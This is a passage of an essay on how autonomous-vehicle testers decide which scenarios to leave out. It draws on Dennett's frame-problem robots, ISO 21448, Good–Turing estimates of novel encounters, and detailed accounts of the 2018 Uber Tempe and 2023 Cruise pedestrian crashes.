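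They also have to decide which groups get their own limit. Dividing pedestrians by four age bands, five kinds of mobility aid and five kinds of clothing gives 100 groups, and testing them all to the same standard would take 30 million encounters without a collision. Using fewer groups makes the work manageable, but if wheelchair users are grouped with other adults, the average again hides the risk to them.

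## Judging what has not yet been seen

Testers can set a separate risk limit for wheelchair users because they know that some pedestrians use wheelchairs. They can't do this for a danger that nobody has thought of. This leads to an argument that relevance criteria are least reliable where they matter most:

1. Testers may leave out a scenario only if they know that it cannot contribute to harm.
2. They can know this only if they have examined the scenario or trust a model that covers it.
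3. The scenarios of most concern are those that nobody has examined and no model covers.

If all this is true, testers are never allowed to leave out the scenarios of most concern, but they can't include them either, because nobody can stage a scenario without first describing it. A scenario that nobody has imagined is missing from the test programme even though no one decided to exclude it.

### What testers can exclude without looking

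The demand for certainty is too strict. Testers can leave out very rare scenarios because they add very little to total risk, and an upper limit on the harm they could cause is enough. Such a limit is hard to find for scenarios that nobody has described.

Physical laws sometimes let a tester rule out objects of a kind that nobody has seen before. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving through a town at 15 m/s, reacts within one second and brakes at 6 m/s². It stops after 3.5 seconds and about 34 metres. If nothing nearby can move faster than 70 m/s (252 km/h), other objects can cover at most 245 metres in that time, so nothing that starts more than 245 + 34 = 279 metres away can hit the vehicle before it stops. This holds for motorcycles, horses and vehicles not yet invented, and the tester doesn't have to list them.

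The limit is still a model, though a very general one, and it fails if the brakes are weaker than the tester assumed. It also excludes very little, because most of what a car's sensors can detect in a town is within 279 metres, and it applies only to collisions. A glass tower a kilometre away is too far away to collide with, but it can reflect the low sun into the camera and hide a cyclist, so distance alone can't rule it out of a test.

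More detailed models exclude more situations, but they are more likely to be wrong. A world model built at design time can exclude slow red cars just because the engineers didn't put any in it. Software that learns from data adds to the problem because it makes decisions in situations its developers did not foresee. Troubitsyna and colleagues call verifying the safety of such decisions an unsolved challenge.

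The remaining claim is that the most worrying scenarios are those nobody has examined. Only real crashes can show whether this is true, and in one of the best-documented crashes the danger was well known.

### A robot that sorts one item at a time

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about robots. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett imagined three robots that each have to rescue a spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it.

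The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows the bomb is also on the wagon but does not work out that the bomb will come along. Its designers then build R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on another proof, when the bomb goes off. The third robot, R2D1, can also tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant ones to a list of things to ignore until the bomb explodes.

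R2D1 may have sorted every item correctly, but it fails because it has to consider each item before ignoring it. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to work with a portion of its knowledge that is "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

This is a broad version of the frame problem. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for the narrower problem of describing, in logic, what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a description of *M* actions and *N* properties generally needs almost *M* × *N* statements about what stays the same. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements.

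Logicians have more or less solved the narrow problem, but philosophers still disagree about the broad one. Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't help, because relevance depends on the context. Taking a cup out of a cupboard leaves the cup ready to fill, which matters if the robot is making tea, and the shelf clear, which matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot would need rules for recognising its context, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that those rules would depend on a still broader context, and so on without end.

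Dennett argues that perfect knowledge of probabilities would not solve the problem either. R1D1 might know that the bomb has a 0.997 probability of staying on the moving wagon. But it would also know that the room has a 0.999996 probability of containing no live elephants, and countless other such facts, and it would still have to find the one that matters.

Test designers who tried to justify every exclusion separately would be in R2D1's position. An engineer who spent one second on each of the ten billion cut-in scenarios would need 317 years without a break. Designers therefore have to exclude whole classes of scenarios for a single reason, as the 279-metre limit does.

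Dennett's criticism of stereotypes also applies to test designers. Some AI researchers gave their programs stock scripts for familiar situations. The programs worked well until something happened that was not in the script, and then a designer had to add a provision for that case. Dennett compares each repair to a bet on which patterns will occur in future. A catalogue of test scenarios that gains one entry after every crash works the same way.

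But designers have advantages that R2D1 lacks. They have months instead of minutes, and they can correct a decision after the vehicle enters service, although road users bear the risk in the meantime. They can also test a random sample of what they left out to estimate how often the rest would lead to harm. The thought experiment is a good reason not to rely on checking exclusions one by one, but it doesn't rule out checking them in other ways.

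### Known and unknown hazards

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is an international standard for harm that can occur even though no part of the vehicle has broken, for instance because a camera cannot cope with glare. It divides scenarios into four groups:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Developers reduce the risk and test whether what remains is acceptable | Developers search for these scenarios and gather evidence that the remaining risk is low |
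| **Not hazardous** | No change needed | No harm, though a search will also turn up some of these |

The aim is to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. Finding a scenario moves it from unknown to known, and improving the vehicle can then make it harmless. Song and colleagues read the standard as requiring tests of all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones. Developers can meet this requirement only for scenarios they have found.

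The table has no category for scenarios that developers have wrongly classified as harmless. These count as known, so people searching for unknown hazards may skip them. A scenario can also become hazardous again after a software update, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. And the people who drive the test cars may know about a scenario that the people who choose the tests don't.

### How often something new turns up

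Nobody can list the unknown scenarios, but testers can estimate how often they will meet one. The method grew out of Alan Turing's code-breaking work in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a vehicle has recorded *N* encounters, and testers have sorted them into types. If *N*₁ types appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is

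*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*.

If 40 types appear exactly once in 10,000 encounters, the chance is about 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%.

To see why this works, we can pick one of the 10,000 encounters at random and pretend that it came last. Its type would have been new at that point only if it appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 40 encounters. The next real encounter has almost the same chance of being a new type, about 0.4%. This estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.6% if another 20 types appear exactly twice. Over the next 1,000 encounters, the vehicle should meet about four new types.

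The Good–Turing estimate that 0.4% of encounters will involve a new type doesn't depend on how harmful the new types are. If one in ten encounters with a new type leads to an injury, new types cause four injuries per 10,000 encounters. If only one in a million does, they cause four per billion.

It also depends on how testers define a type. The same 10,000 encounters could give very different results:

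| How testers sort the encounters | Types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters count as "traffic" | 0 | 0% |
| By road user and manoeuvre | 40 | 0.4% |
| Also by weather, light and clothing | 900 | 9% |
| Every encounter is its own type | 10,000 | 100% |

Testers could reasonably put two encounters in different types if the difference between them could affect how the vehicle handles them. But this requires testers to know already which differences are relevant, which is the judgement they wanted to check.

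The encounters must also be a random sample of the traffic in which the vehicle will operate. Ten thousand encounters in a Phoenix summer do not establish how the vehicle will perform in a Chicago winter, and staged tests are not a random sample of any traffic.

### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the car's human operator failing to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its risk assessment.

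The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. It could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 m/s², the hardest braking the software allowed. But the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the rules it followed:

- It gave most objects a typical goal. A vehicle, for example, would usually follow its lane. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal, although the software could predict a path from her movement if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
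- When it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.
- It treated an object of unknown type as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
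| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. It then held back the brakes for one second as a precaution against false alarms. After that it still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed emergency braking only if it could prevent a collision altogether.

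Two of the rules are clearly judgements of irrelevance. One treated an object's earlier positions as irrelevant once its classification changed, and the other treated an unknown object as irrelevant if it was beside the car's path. The missing goal is harder to interpret. The investigators write that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", but they don't report that anyone decided to ignore them. The omission may have been an oversight, or Uber may have planned to add the goal later.

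In any case, the danger was known. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered such crossings. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk that developers should anticipate. The crash is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the most concerning scenarios are those nobody has examined.

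A simple test might still have missed the fault. If a pedestrian without a bicycle had crossed at the same place, the software might have recognised her throughout and predicted her path correctly. The failure required both a crossing away from a crosswalk and an unstable classification, so a simulator that gave the software the true type of every object could not have produced it.

### What the car did after the collision

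On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The evidence in this case is less independent than in Tempe. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, wrote the main report, which the company filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report deals mostly with what Cruise told the authorities, and includes a partly redacted technical analysis by an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the report and the analysis to reconstruct the events.

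The clearest judgement of irrelevance came before the impact. At 4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for this possibility. Like R1, it had the facts but did not combine them. A relevance criterion that compares each road user only with the ego vehicle can also miss a collision between two other road users.

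The dragging had a different cause. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would in many cases pull the car over and in others keep it where it was, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software misclassified this frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. The documents don't show that anyone at Cruise had judged a person under the car to be irrelevant. But the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so it can't have waited for a remote assistant to check whether anyone was trapped.

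According to Koopman, in Quinn Emanuel's report Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian in this crash as impractical, using terms like "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". He concludes that developers' personal sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. The remarks suggest how easily staff could have dismissed such a scenario in a planning meeting, but they came after the crash, so they can't explain why earlier tests had missed the problem.

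Limiting tests to preventable crashes could also have hidden the fault. The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane only 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, whereas JAMA's model driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking. By that standard the collision was unpreventable, so testers could have left it out, along with the dragging that followed, which a careful driver could easily have avoided. Even the consultancy accepted in its analysis that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. A simulation that stops at the first contact would also miss the dragging. Koopman also argues that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane.

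Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%, so the company could easily have driven that far without discovering the fault. Over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven, a fleet with the same fault would have, on average, between 3 and 27 such collisions.

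### Testing what the selection left out

Testers can look for wrongful exclusions before release by running a random sample of the scenarios they excluded. Suppose they reserve 5% of one million simulated runs, or 50,000 runs, for this. If the vehicle fails in one in 1,000 of the excluded scenarios, they can expect about 50 failures, so they will almost certainly discover the mistake. If they see no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 6 in 100,000. This bound is still 60 times as high as a failure rate of one in a million, so random testing is much better at finding common failures than rare ones.

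It also draws only on what the simulator contains. If no simulated pedestrian ever pushes a bicycle, more runs will not produce one.

Automated scenario discovery makes the search more efficient. Song and colleagues describe programs that look for dangerous starting conditions, learn to change the behaviour of other road users during a run, or reconstruct crashes from written reports. Javanmardi and colleagues' 2026 program searches for dangerous scenarios that differ from one another. Developers have also begun to use large language models to turn crash reports and traffic rules into scenarios.

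These programs can find combinations that no engineer would have thought of, but what they search for depends on what their designers chose to measure. For example, scoring scenarios by how close the cars come to a collision does not direct the search toward what a car does after one. Song and colleagues found that every approach had weaknesses, and they recommend combining several.

### Learning from vehicles in service

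Real traffic contains things that nobody put into a simulator, so developers also have to learn from vehicles in service. Dennett suggests that a robot should be capable of surprise, which requires it to have expected something else. Engineers can apply this idea by making a record whenever an object does something the software did not predict. They could also record every object whose classification changes several times within a few seconds. If classifications had changed like this on Uber's earlier trips, such a record could have revealed the problem before anyone died.

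Crash records alone would have given little warning of the Tempe crash. In the 18 months before it, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, according to the NTSB. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and no Uber car hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. The operators could tag unusual events on a tablet, but such tags help only if someone looks for patterns in them.

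Troubitsyna and colleagues recommend updating a system's safety case with data from the field. They note that manual evaluation is slow and that automated evaluation could help keep pace with frequent software releases.

Incident reports let outsiders question a company's judgements. In October 2023 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It had received two mandatory reports of crashes involving pedestrians, and had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles the following month. But outsiders depend on the reports being complete, and Koopman points out that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA about a crash that October left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

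Once developers find a wrong judgement, they have to correct the rule behind it as well as that case. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the harm. The company then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version and reported that it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

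That result shows that the new software can handle the crash that prompted the changes. To find out whether it can handle similar ones, testers would have to vary the scene, for example with someone pushing a shopping trolley or a wheelchair.

Developers can make such corrections easier by recording why they made each exclusion and what observation would prove it wrong. For the rule that ignored unknown objects beside the car's path, that observation could be an unknown object entering the path within three seconds. The vehicles could then count these cases, including those in which nobody gets hurt.
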